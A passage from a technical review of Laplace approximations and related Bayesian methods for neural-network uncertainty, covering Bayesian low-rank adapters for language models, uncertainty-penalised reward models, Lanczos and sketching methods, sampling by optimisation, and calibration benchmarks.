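Several later methods also treat adapters as uncertain but do not use Laplace's method. *BLoB* (2024) learns a mean and a variance for each entry of A during fine-tuning. ScalaBL (2025) does the same for only r numbers per layer, placed between A and B. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) starts from a trained adapter, as Laplace-LoRA does, but does not compute curvature. It adds Gaussian noise to the adapter and searches for the highest noise level at which performance on a reference data set drops by no more than a set tolerance.

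In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) treat the entries of A and B as certain. They learn the probability that each of the r components is switched on, then average predictions over ten random on/off patterns. They report excellent calibration with no loss of accuracy. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) builds a sparse Gaussian process into the adapter, and *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) draws adapters from a random walk instead of a Gaussian. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the Laplace approach without adapters, computing K-FAC curvature at a fixed checkpoint of a diffusion language model.

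The broadest comparison so far is unfavourable to Laplace-LoRA. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion weights, including versions that accept images. They criticise the usual test questions. On one of the six sets that Yang and colleagues used, fine-tuning now raises accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the adapter has little to learn and the comparison mostly measures calibration on familiar questions. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was about as good as BLoB and the training-free method at every model size.

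Samplawski and colleagues varied the amount of Winogrande training data. The Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than plain fine-tuning on small training sets, but all methods' scores converged as the data grew. On medical images with heavy added noise, Laplace-LoRA and the other Bayesian adapters were appropriately less certain about the questions they got wrong. Temperature scaling was also competitive on these images.

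Laplace-LoRA did worst in *active learning*, which uses the model's uncertainty to choose the examples people should label next. Training started with ten examples and added ten more per round. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than the non-Bayesian ones. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that its curvature estimate was poor. This is plausible because a model that fits a handful of examples with near certainty gets almost no curvature from them, so the width of the Gaussian depends almost entirely on the prior.

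They also found that Laplace-LoRA's memory use at prediction time grew much faster with model size than that of any other method. The linearised prediction needs derivatives for each new question, whereas the sampling methods only run the model forwards, one draw at a time. This is consistent with the small overhead that Yang and colleagues reported, which was for fitting.

Samplawski and colleagues recommend temperature scaling to anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier and can collect validation data. Among the Bayesian methods, they prefer BLoB, ScalaBL and the training-free method. Several of these researchers also developed ScalaBL. The study used the settings from each method's original code rather than retuning them for the new models. Retuning might narrow the gaps in calibration but would not remove the memory problem.

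### Reward models

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers during training or when selecting among them. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. They model the probability that the first answer is better as the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As n grows, the search increasingly finds answers that the reward model overrates, a problem called *reward overoptimisation*. In one case of extreme training against a reward model, that model gave 7.1 to an answer that degenerated into endless repetition of "ensure quality", while a larger and more reliable reward model gave it −0.9.

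In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model, so that each answer's score has a variance. This variance should be large for answers unlike the training data. They then subtracted a penalty from each score, equal to k times either the standard deviation or the variance. With k = 1 and the standard deviation penalty, an answer that scores 4 with standard deviation 2 drops to 2, while an answer that scores 3 with standard deviation 0.5 drops only to 2.5 and now ranks higher.

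Training on pairs fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so part of the variance may be common to all answers to that prompt. The variance penalty subtracts this common part equally from every answer's score, so it does not change the ranking. Under the standard-deviation penalty, a large common part makes the penalties for different answers more similar, which weakens their effect on the ranking.

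The 2024 experiment used a reward model with 70 million weights to choose among n answers to each of 1,000 prompts, with n up to 12,500. Another reward model, with seven billion weights, had labelled the training pairs and also scored the chosen answers. Without a penalty, this score rose at first and then fell as n grew. Both penalties reduced the decline, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better for small n. An ensemble of reward models clearly beat a single one, and adding Laplace-LoRA to each member improved the ensemble further.

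The formula for this combination averages the members' scores and penalises only the uncertainty within each member. It leaves out the disagreement between members, which Thodberg included in 1993, so it may understate the uncertainty. Yang and colleagues state that the benefit extends to reinforcement learning, but they present results only for best-of-n sampling. The judge was also a model, so the experiment does not show that people would prefer the answers chosen with a penalty.

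Later reward models represent uncertainty in other ways. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward itself as unknown and infers it from a few example preferences supplied with the prompt, so users can change what the model rewards without retraining it.

### Adapter uncertainty and truth

The variance from Laplace-LoRA measures how much a score could change among adapters that fit the fine-tuning data about equally well. A large variance is a useful warning that these data did not determine the answer. The variance is weak evidence about whether the answer is true, because the curvature comes only from the fine-tuning data and the method treats the billions of pretrained weights as certain. The error bar can be wide for a question unlike the fine-tuning data even if the pretrained model would answer it correctly, and narrow for a question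 that resembles them even if the answer rests on a misconception from pretraining. Consistently wrong labels in the fine-tuning data shrink the variance just as correct ones do.

The linearised prediction normally needs one backward pass for each option, which makes it harder to use in practice for free text. The tests of Laplace-LoRA used a few fixed options, but Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so treating each one as an option would take 32,000 backward passes for every token generated.

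Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model may split its probability between starting with "Paris" and starting with "The capital", even when nearly all its likely answers name the same city. *Semantic entropy* addresses this by generating several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and measuring how the answers spread across the groups. Zhang and colleagues object that such measures use only outputs and miss part of the uncertainty that comes from fine-tuning on little data. Drawing a different adapter for each generated answer would capture some of that uncertainty, but a model that gives the same false answer under every draw would still appear certain. Finding such errors requires checking the answers against an outside source.

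## Using all the weights without forming the matrix

The linearised Laplace approximation can treat all the weights of a large network as uncertain without building the curvature matrix. Many calculations need only the product of that matrix with a vector. Automatic differentiation, which also computes the gradients during training, can compute this product directly. For a network with 25 million weights, such a vector takes up only 100 megabytes at 32-bit precision.

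### Multiplying by the curvature

The data part of the GGN is the sum of JₙᵀΛₙJₙ over the training examples. To multiply it by a vector v, work from right to left for each example:

1. Compute Jₙv, the rate at which the outputs change as the weights move along v. Forward-mode automatic differentiation does this in one forward pass.
2. Multiply by Λₙ, the small matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the outputs, and call the result u.
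3. Compute Jₙᵀu by ordinary backpropagation, using uᵀf as the loss and holding u fixed.

Adding the results gives the product. In the two-weight chain, both entries of the Jacobian are 0.949 and Λ is 1. For v = (1, 0), step 1 gives 0.949 and step 3 gives (0.9, 0.9), which is the first column of the GGN without the prior.

Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, estimate that a matrix-vector product takes about twice as much computation as a gradient. One product over the whole training set therefore takes as long as two epochs of training, and a hundred take as long as 200 epochs, so researchers often estimate the curvature from part of the data. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* used 2,000 text strings for a molecule generator trained on 1.25 million. The direction of highest curvature settled soon after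 the sample passed 1,000 strings, except in one run that probably failed to converge.

### The Lanczos method

The Lanczos method, published in 1950, finds the directions of highest curvature from such products alone:

1. Choose a random vector q₁ of length 1.
2. Multiply the latest vector qⱼ by the matrix, and record aⱼ, the dot product of the result with qⱼ.
3. Subtract the parts of the result that lie along qⱼ and qⱼ₋₁. Record the length of the remainder as bⱼ, and divide by it to get qⱼ₊₁.
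4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are m vectors.
5. Build an m × m matrix T with the values aⱼ on the diagonal and bⱼ next to it, and find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

The largest eigenvalues of T approximate the largest curvatures of the full matrix. The entries of each eigenvector of T are the coefficients for combining q₁, …, q_m into the corresponding direction in weight space. The method finds high curvatures first because every product multiplies each component of a vector by its curvature. After three products, a component with curvature 99 has grown almost a million times more than one with curvature 1.

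In exact arithmetic, all the vectors are perpendicular and the recurrence only needs the last three. In practice, rounding errors keep the vectors from staying perpendicular. The usual fix is to make each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones, which means storing them all. With 25 million weights, 100 vectors take up 10 gigabytes.

Let the columns of U be the k leading directions and s₁, …, s_k their curvatures. Adding the prior precision α and inverting gives the covariance

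Σ ≈ (1/α) (I − U D Uᵀ), where D is diagonal with entries sᵢ/(sᵢ + α).

The output variance at x is then the squared length of J(x), minus a correction for each stored direction, all divided by α. Weber and colleagues' library offers this Lanczos approximation. On a noisy sine wave, with the prior and noise level tuned by gradient descent on the NLL, the approximation gave an NLL of 0.50, compared with 0.51 for the full matrix and 2.58 for the diagonal. Tuning only the prior, by grid search, raised its NLL to 1.38, so the tuning mattered more than the truncation in this small test.

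### What happens to the dropped directions

Low-rank Laplace gives the directions it drops either the full prior variance or none, depending on the formula, which is why descriptions of the method disagree. The formula above truncates the curvature and then adds the prior, so a dropped direction has precision α and variance 1/α. The alternative inverts the matrix only within the stored directions, which truncates the covariance and leaves zero variance in the dropped ones.

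Suppose a model has three weights with data curvatures of 99, 9 and 1, a prior precision of 1, and an output that responds equally to all three weights. We keep only the direction with curvature 99.

| Covariance | Variance of weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Truncated curvature plus prior | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.01 |
| Truncated covariance | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

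Truncating the curvature can only make the error bars too wide, because it discards information from the data, while truncating the covariance can only make them too narrow. Keeping two directions reduces both errors, giving output variances of 1.11 and 0.11 respectively.

The first error is easy to check, because dropping a direction with curvature λ multiplies its variance by 1 + λ/α. If every dropped curvature is below a tenth of α, no variance is more than 10% too large. The second error has no such limit. Miani and colleagues note that the curvatures of trained networks fall off exponentially, so a few directions capture most of the curvature matrix. But the largest entries of the covariance come from the directions with the least curvature.

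### Estimating the missing variance

*Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (Fifen, Karambal and Hennig, 2026) starts from the truncated covariance and restores the variance it discards. The method runs m Lanczos steps on the full precision matrix, including the prior. After these steps, the only link between the explored and unexplored directions is the length of the last remainder, b_m. The formula accounts for this link exactly, then gives all the remaining directions the same variance, chosen so that the total variance is correct. In the three-weight example, weights 2 and 3 would each get a variance of 0.30. The output variance would be exactly 0.61, although one weight's variance is too large and the other's too small.

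To estimate the common variance without forming the full matrix, the method draws random vectors and removes the explored directions from each. A short Lanczos run from each vector then estimates the sum of the variances in the unexplored directions. The bias of this estimate falls exponentially with the length of the runs, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of random vectors. A single variance works poorly if the curvatures of the unexplored directions differ greatly.

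They tested the method on two networks by comparing the spread of the outputs with that of the exact Laplace posterior. The table gives the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero for a perfect match. They used 1,000 Lanczos steps on FashionMNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10.

| Covariance | FashionMNIST, 11,878 weights | CIFAR-10, 672,890 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 5.25 | 0.361 |
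| K-FAC | 0.976 | 0.391 |
| Nyström | 7.90 | 0.377 |
| Lanczos with restored variance | 0.016 | below 0.0001 |

The scores on test labels differed much less. On FashionMNIST, the NLL was 0.2499 with the new method, 0.2498 with the exact posterior, 0.2536 with the diagonal and 0.2613 with the trained network. The diagonal had a slightly lower ECE than the new method (0.0152 against 0.0168), despite its far larger divergence.

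Fifen and colleagues also tested a low-rank covariance that gives every dropped direction the full prior variance. On CIFAR-10, it was closer to the exact posterior than the new method when both used 20 directions (a divergence of 0.070 against 0.152), 50 or 100. With 200, the new method was closer (0.009 against 0.031). On FashionMNIST, keeping the prior variance made the error bars far too wide, and the ECE was still 0.114 with 1,000 directions.

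They attribute the difference to the share of weight-space directions that have any curvature. They computed the curvature from only 200 images and scaled it up to represent the full training set. With ten classes, 200 images can give curvature to at most 2,000 directions. That is 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 network's dimensions but 17% of the FashionMNIST network's, so the prior variance is correct for a larger share of directions on CIFAR-10.

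The choice of directions may matter even more. The FashionMNIST baseline kept the directions that contribute most to the output variance, rather than those with the highest curvature, so it could assign the full prior variance to directions that the data determine well. The new method estimated the common variance on FashionMNIST at between 93% and 98% of the prior variance. This suggests that simply adding the prior to the Lanczos curvature might have worked nearly as well, but Fifen and colleagues did not test that formula on the same Lanczos run.

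### Keeping only a few directions

*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (October 2026) takes the opposite approach. It keeps a handful of high-curvature directions, gives all others zero variance, and mostly makes predictions with the original network. The paper argues that weakly curved directions have large variances, so draws along them can leave the region where the Gaussian is accurate and distort the predictions.

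The variance in the kept directions shrinks as the data set grows, so a few of them soon contribute very little uncertainty. To correct this, the study proposes using the average loss per example in the posterior instead of the total. This divides the data's curvature by N, the number of training examples, so the whole training set counts only as much as one example. The study then adds directions one at a time, resetting the prior variance each time, until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of held-out targets.

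On a one-dimensional regression problem with 50 training points, the average loss needed 2 directions and the standard posterior needed 31. With 1,000 points, the average loss still needed 2, while the standard posterior needed 43 and its mean prediction had become visibly worse. On measurements of concrete strength, with a network of about a million weights, the average loss needed 3 directions, while the standard posterior covered only about 60% of the targets even with 50 directions.

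Linearising the network restored the mean prediction but not the coverage. On the one-dimensional problem with 50 directions, intervals of two standard deviations covered about 75% of the targets with 100 training points and 40% with 1,000.

These intervals include only the uncertainty about the weights, but the held-out targets also contain noise. A short calculation suggests that this omission explains much of the low coverage. In the linearised network, each direction in weight space that the data determine well adds, on average, σ²/N to the output variance at the training inputs. With 1,000 training points, 50 such directions add 0.05σ². An interval of two standard deviations extends 0.45σ on each side and covers about 35% of Gaussian noise, close to the observed 40%. With 100 training points, the same calculation gives 84%.

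With the average loss, each such direction instead adds about σ², so two or three directions roughly make up for the missing noise. Adding σ² to the predictive variance would account for the noise directly, without changing the posterior. The experiments therefore do not show that the standard posterior needs many weakly curved directions to cover new targets.

The average loss also worsened the results of the molecule generator, which has 1.6 million weights. With the trained weights, 8,692 of 10,000 generated strings were valid molecules. With the average loss, the number fell to 6,863 with one uncertain direction and 4,435 with three. The standard posterior left it almost unchanged.

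### Sampling by optimisation

Truncation can be avoided altogether by drawing samples from the full Gaussian. Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace*, obtain each sample by solving a least-squares problem with random targets. Let H = Σₙ JₙᵀΛₙJₙ + αI be the posterior precision. To draw a vector z with mean zero and covariance H⁻¹:

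1. For each training example, draw noise εₙ with mean zero and covariance Λₙ⁻¹.
2. Draw θ₀ from the prior, a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance I/α.
3. Find the z that minimises

½ Σₙ (Jₙz − εₙ)ᵀΛₙ(Jₙz − εₙ) + (α/2) ‖z − θ₀‖².

This fits the linearised network to pure noise, with weight decay that pulls towards a random point instead of zero. Setting the gradient to zero gives

z = H⁻¹ (αθ₀ + Σₙ JₙᵀΛₙεₙ).

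The first term in the brackets has covariance αI and the second has covariance Σₙ JₙᵀΛₙJₙ. They are independent, so their sum has covariance H, and z has covariance H⁻¹HH⁻¹ = H⁻¹, as required. With one weight, a data curvature of 9 and α = 1, the sum has variance 10. Dividing by 10² gives the posterior variance, 0.1.

Gradient descent on small batches can solve this problem, but random noise is hard to fit and makes the gradients erratic. Antorán and colleagues therefore expand the square and move the noise into the penalty:

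½ Σₙ zᵀJₙᵀΛₙJₙz + (α/2) ‖z − θ₀ − (1/α) Σₙ JₙᵀΛₙεₙ‖².

This objective differs from the original only by a constant, so the solution is the same. The noise is now in a term whose gradient is known exactly at every step. Antorán and colleagues prove that this reduces gradient variance at the start of optimisation. Near the solution, it does so only if the prior is strong enough relative to the data.

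Stopping early brings back the truncation errors, because gradient descent is slowest in the directions with the least curvature. When it stops, the variance in these directions is still roughly the prior variance if it started from θ₀, and almost none if it started from zero.

### Updating the prior from samples

The same samples can set the prior precision. MacKay's rule is α = γ/‖θ‖², where γ is the number of well-determined parameters. Computing γ directly would require inverting H, but it also equals the average of

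Σₙ (Jₙz)ᵀΛₙ(Jₙz)

over posterior samples z, which measures how much the samples move the training outputs. In the one-weight example, z has variance 0.1 and the data curvature is 9, so γ is 0.9, the same as 9/(9 + 1).

The algorithm alternates between finding the best weights of the linearised network, drawing samples, and updating α. For regression with Gaussian noise, these steps never lower the evidence if they are computed exactly. This guarantee does not hold for classifiers, whose loss is not quadratic.

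A network with normalisation layers would normally need a separate prior precision for each layer. Antorán and colleagues need only one shared constant, α, because they make each weight's prior precision proportional to its diagonal entry in the GGN. When rescaling enlarges a weight, this entry shrinks, so the prior widens by the right amount.

Each sample z gives a prediction f(x, θ*) + J(x)z, which takes one forward-mode pass to compute. Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 on ImageNet. With 50 samples, the estimated standard deviation of a single output has a relative error of about 10%.

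The largest classifier Antorán and colleagues used was a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights, applied to ImageNet's 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes. They also used an 18-layer residual network with 11 million weights on CIFAR-100. The method saves memory but still requires a lot of computation, because fitting each sample takes an optimisation over all the weights.

### Error bars for tomography

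Antorán and colleagues applied their method to tomography, which reconstructs the inside of an object from measurements taken through it. They used a U-Net, an image-to-image network, with two million weights and 251,000 output pixels. The covariance matrix of the pixels alone would take 252 gigabytes. Each posterior sample gives a whole image, so the samples preserve the correlations between pixels without this matrix.

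Because this problem has far fewer observations than weights, they used the Gaussian process form of the solution:

z = θ₀ + (1/α) Jᵀ (Λ⁻¹ + JJᵀ/α)⁻¹ (ε − Jθ₀).

Here J, Λ and ε combine the quantities for all training outputs. The formula, known as Matheron's rule, takes a draw from the prior and corrects it to agree with the noisy observations. An iterative solver such as conjugate gradients can handle the linear system using only matrix-vector products. The solver has to work with all the observations at once, so this form does not suit very large training sets.

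### Sketching the Lanczos vectors

Lanczos vectors take up a lot of memory because each has one entry per weight. Miani and colleagues reduce the memory needed by *sketching*, which compresses a long vector into a much shorter one while approximately preserving lengths and dot products. They flip the signs of the entries at random, apply a Fourier transform, and keep a random subset of the results.

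They use this to compute an uncertainty score, rather than a full predictive distribution:

score(x) = ‖J(x)‖² − ‖J(x)U‖².

The score measures how much of the Jacobian lies outside the k leading curvature directions. It is what α times the Laplace variance becomes if the data determine those directions completely and the prior alone determines the rest. Computing it takes these steps:

1. Run Lanczos without correcting for rounding errors, so that only the last three long vectors are in memory.
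2. Sketch each vector as soon as it is complete, and store only the sketch.
3. At the end, make the short vectors perpendicular to each other.
4. For a new input, sketch its Jacobian and compare it with the stored vectors.

Miani and colleagues prove that making the vectors perpendicular after sketching them gives nearly the same result as doing so before. For an error of ε, storing the k directions then takes roughly k²/ε² numbers in total, up to logarithmic factors, instead of k numbers per weight. With 25 million weights and 100 directions, using million-entry sketches reduces the total memory from 10 gigabytes to 400 megabytes.

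Sketching adds noise, but the memory it saves allows many more directions. Miani and colleagues found that when memory was tight, the extra directions were worth the noise and their score consistently outperformed existing methods. The noise matters most for familiar inputs, whose true scores are close to zero. Suppose J(x) has length 1 and the part inside the leading directions has length 0.99, so the score is 0.02. An error of up to 0.05 in the second length can put the score anywhere between −0.08 and 0.12. Uncorrected Lanczos can also become unstable, so Miani and colleagues find the first few directions with the standard method and subtract them from the matrix before sketching the rest.

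### Alternating projections

*Bayes without Underfitting* (2024) uses a similar idea to define a Gaussian distribution over weights. This Gaussian has equal variance in every direction in the kernel of the GGN and zero variance in directions orthogonal to the kernel. Moving the weights within the kernel leaves the training outputs unchanged to first order.

To sample from it, draw a standard Gaussian vector v and remove the part that would change a training output:

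v − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jv.

For CIFAR-10, JJᵀ is as large as the kernel matrix of the equivalent Gaussian process. *Alternating projections* avoid forming this matrix by processing the data in batches. To project a vector onto the directions that change no training output, the method removes the part of the vector that affects the first batch, then the part that affects the second, and so on. Each removal can bring back some of what an earlier one removed, so the method cycles through the batches until the vector stops changing appreciably. With 32 images per batch and ten classes, each batch's version of JJᵀ has only 320 rows.

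How quickly the vector settles depends on how similar the batches are. With three weights, one batch with Jacobian (1, 0, 0) and another with (1, 1, 0), only the third weight is free. Starting from (1, 1, 1), the first projection gives (0, 1, 1), the second gives (−0.5, 0.5, 1), and projecting for the first batch again gives (0, 0.5, 1). Each further round halves the unwanted part, so ten rounds reduce it to about a thousandth. If the two Jacobians were 6 degrees apart instead of 45, each round would remove only about 1% of it.

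The Gaussian also leaves out the uncertainty that remains in directions the data constrain. In the two-weight linear model with twelve examples at (1, 1), it gives the correct standard deviation of 1.41 at (1, −1), but zero instead of 0.28 at (1, 1). If the training outputs outnumber the weights, there may be no free directions left, and the Gaussian then gives zero uncertainty everywhere. The protection against underfitting is exact only for the linearised network, because of the higher-order effects that Roy and colleagues described.

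## How well calibrated the results are

Most results so far come from studies that tested one new variant against a few others. In 2021, Daxberger and colleagues ran a broader comparison. They first looked for the best way to configure the Laplace approximation, then tested it against the main alternatives.

### Choosing a default configuration

They described each variant by four choices: which weights to treat as uncertain, how to approximate the curvature, how to set the prior, and how to turn the posterior into predictions. They tried most combinations on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and recorded the computation needed and the performance on images from inside and outside the training distribution.

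For networks that were already trained, treating only the last layer as uncertain usually worked better than treating all the weights as uncertain. Daxberger and colleagues attribute this to less underfitting. Adjusting the prior during training worked reliably only with all weights uncertain. On CIFAR-10, it could outperform the variants fitted after training when there was no data augmentation (random changes to the training images), but it only matched them with augmentation, where good training settings are well known.

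K-FAC was the best compromise among the curvature approximations. On FashionMNIST, a small convolutional network had an NLL of 0.282 with K-FAC, 0.302 with the diagonal and 0.285 with the full GGN. Predictions took 31 seconds with K-FAC and 63 with the full GGN. But the full GGN was better at detecting out-of-distribution images, with an AUC of 0.876 against 0.836 for K-FAC.

The resulting default is a last-layer approximation with K-FAC, fitted after training. It sets the prior precision by maximising the evidence and computes class probabilities with the extended probit approximation. Daxberger and colleagues also tested a more cautious variant that uses the full empirical Fisher matrix of the last layer. The variant may be more cautious because that matrix tends to make the error bars too wide.

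### Laplace against the alternatives

The benchmark included four other methods:

- A *deep ensemble* trains several networks from different random starts, here five, and averages their predictions.
- *Variational inference* learns a mean and a variance for every weight during training.
- *Monte Carlo sampling* collects weight settings from a deliberately noisy training run. The version tested here repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, so that the run can visit several minima.
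- *SWAG* fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through after the network has already learned the task. It then averages the predictions of 30 draws.

The table shows results for a residual network with about 2.7 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. The foreign images were house numbers, scene photographs, and objects from the CIFAR-100 classes.

| Method | Mean confidence on foreign images | Detection AUC | Memory |
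|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 76.1% | 92.1% | 11 MB |
| Deep ensemble | 65.4% | 94.0% | 55 MB |
| Variational inference | 58.8% | 88.7% | 22 MB |
| Monte Carlo sampling | 69.4% | 90.6% | 132 MB |
| SWAG | 68.1% | 91.3% | 440 MB |
| Laplace, default | 69.0% | 92.2% | 12 MB |
| Laplace, cautious | 55.7% | 92.4% | – |

Both Laplace variants lowered the network's confidence on foreign images but barely improved detection of them. The ensemble improved detection by about two points, mostly on the house numbers, where its AUC was 95.4%, compared with 91.8% for the trained network. Variational inference made the network much less confident and worse at detection.

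Confidence can fall while the ranking, and therefore the AUC, stays the same. Suppose a two-class network gives a familiar image a score of 4 and a foreign image a score of 2. If both scores have variance 8, the probit approximation divides both by 2.04. Confidence drops from 98% to 88% on the familiar image and from 88% to 73% on the foreign one, but the familiar image still ranks higher. The ranking improves only if foreign images get larger variances than familiar images with similar scores. Last-layer Laplace cannot produce these larger variances if the network maps foreign images to familiar features.

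If every score has the same variance, moderation is the same as temperature scaling. The CIFAR-10 benchmark did not include temperature scaling, so it does not show how much of the drop in confidence could have come from dividing every score by a single constant.

On ordinary test images, the default Laplace approximation had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of all the methods and kept the trained network's accuracy. Daxberger and colleagues also tested the methods on rotated digits and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where all of them clearly improved on the trained network. The cautious Laplace variant did best on these images but was slightly less well calibrated on ordinary ones.

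Laplace's clearest advantage was that its default variant added almost no training or prediction time. Ensembles, variational inference and Monte Carlo sampling took two to five times as long as a single network. SWAG nearly doubled the training time and took more than ten times as long to predict. Replacing the probit formula with sampled scores made Laplace only about 20% slower.

### Natural changes in the data

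Rotating digits or adding noise to photographs is an artificial way to make data unfamiliar. Daxberger and colleagues therefore also used five data sets from WILDS, a collection in which the test data differ from the training data for practical reasons:

| Task | What changes | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | Hospital | DenseNet-121 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Region and year | DenseNet-121 |
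| Spotting toxic online comments | Demographic group mentioned | DistilBERT |
| Rating the sentiment of product reviews | Reviewer | DistilBERT |
| Estimating wealth from satellite images | Country | ResNet-18 |

Last-layer Laplace was applied to existing networks, with its prior precision tuned on validation data from the domains seen in training. It was much better calibrated than the trained networks alone, and about as well calibrated as temperature scaling and ensembles, especially on the shifted data. Temperature scaling does not apply to the wealth estimates, because that task is regression.

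These results are good evidence for using Laplace over uncorrected probabilities, but weaker evidence for using it over temperature scaling, which gave comparable calibration on the four classification tasks by fitting one constant to the same validation data. The ensembles were also unusual because they combined networks that the WILDS developers had trained with different methods, so some members were less accurate than the network that Laplace started from.

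### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, the largest recent comparison that includes Laplace, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen methods on the part of a network's error that better knowledge could remove, which they call the *regret*. They did not measure calibration. They used CIFAR-10H, for which about fifty people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and treated the share of people choosing each class as the true probability.

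Suppose people labelling a blurry image split evenly between "cat" and "dog", and the network gives each label a probability of 0.5. The network's regret is zero, because no other prediction would fit the labels better. If everyone labels another image "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, its regret is −log 0.55, or about 0.60. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be higher for the second image.

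Paplhám and colleagues scored each method by removing the images to which it assigned the highest uncertainty and measuring the average regret on the rest, for every possible number of removals. They rescaled the result so that 0 means perfect ordering and 1 means random ordering. The table gives this score and the equivalent score for total error, for an 18-layer residual network with about 11 million weights.

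| Method | Ordering by regret | Ordering by total error |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.153 | 0.058 |
| SWAG | 0.246 | 0.288 |
| Variational inference | 0.375 | 0.380 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.476 | 0.506 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.478 | 0.495 |
| Dropout, 10% of units | 0.540 | 0.573 |

Evidential networks, which learn to output a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities in a single pass, clearly performed best. Last-layer Laplace came seventh of fourteen on regret and matched an ensemble of five networks. Its aleatoric uncertainty estimate ordered the images by regret slightly better than its epistemic estimate did (0.466 against 0.476). The two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.92, so the epistemic estimate added little information about which images were risky.

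The best method also depends on the task. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking of methods by regret was almost unrelated to their ranking by out-of-distribution detection, with a rank correlation of 0.18 when the out-of-distribution images came from CIFAR-100 and 0.04 when they were less similar to CIFAR-10. Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which decision an uncertainty estimate is meant to support. They used one architecture per data set, so the rankings may change with other networks.

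Recent evidence is mixed on whether it is enough to use only the last layer. When Nodet and George looked for misclassified CIFAR-10 images with a vision transformer, their two linearised estimators both reached an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.80 for an ensemble of ten networks. Restricting the estimators to the last layer lowered their scores to 0.68 and 0.71. With a residual network, the same restriction lowered one estimator's score from 0.85 to 0.67. Wilson and colleagues found that using only the last layer usually made results only slightly worse. Nodet and George's estimators differ from Laplace in directions the data do not constrain, so their result may not fully apply to Laplace.

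Laplace did worse on a larger model in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). The study measured uncertainty by comparing a robot-control model of 550 million weights with a second version, which was either trained separately or drawn from a last-layer Laplace posterior. Uncertainty tracked the robot's success rate much more closely when the second version was trained separately. Fitting Laplace took about five hours per checkpoint on one graphics card, longer than training the second model. The result may not apply to other versions of Laplace, because this one used a diagonal curvature matrix, which had already done significantly worse than K-FAC in 2021.

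For language models with up to 14 billion weights, Samplawski and colleagues likewise preferred temperature scaling or other Bayesian adapters to Laplace-LoRA.

Ensembles are still the usual baseline for comparison. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library with its own benchmarks, tested a vision transformer with about 86 million weights on ImageNet. Combining three separately trained copies raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.2% and gave the lowest NLL, 0.65. Temperature scaling then improved the ensemble's calibration further.

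In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate last-layer Laplace medium for calibration, and ensembles high for both calibration and out-of-distribution detection. Their rating of Laplace rests mainly on experiments from 2020. They also cite studies in which the ensembles' advantage shrank once researchers properly calibrated the individual networks or the final predictions. Comparing an ensemble with a Laplace approximation can therefore be misleading if only one of them has been tuned.

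### Choosing what to measure next

Uncertainty estimates can also guide decisions. *Bayesian optimisation* looks for the best input to an expensive process, such as the recipe that gives the strongest material. It fits a model to the results so far, uses the model's predictions and error bars to choose the next experiment, and repeats. The error bars matter because the best input may lie in an untested region.

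The standard model for Bayesian optimisation is a Gaussian process with a simple kernel. In *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) replaced it with a neural network and a linearised Laplace approximation. They started from 20 random points and chose each new point by its *expected improvement*, the average amount by which it should beat the best result so far.

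Laplace matched or beat a tuned Gaussian process on three optimisation problems. Two were standard test functions of two variables, and the third had 784 variables and required reconstructing a particular image of a handwritten digit. On the image problem, the Gaussian process did about as badly as random search, while Laplace came close to the target within a few steps. A convolutional network gave more consistent results than a fully connected one.

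Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the gains to the networks' more accurate predictions. The experiments therefore show that the combination works, but they don't show that its error bars are better than a Gaussian process's. Choosing each point took longer with Laplace, because the search has to differentiate through the network and its Jacobian, but the exact Gaussian process ran out of memory after about 800 steps. Fitting Laplace after training worked about as well as tuning the prior during training and took less computation.

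The method can fail when the search has no boundaries. Far from the data, a ReLU network's output and its standard deviation both change in proportion to distance. Suppose the search maximises the predicted value plus two standard deviations. If the prediction falls by 1 per unit of distance and the standard deviation rises by 1, the total rises by 1 per unit, so the search keeps choosing more distant points even though their predicted values are lower.

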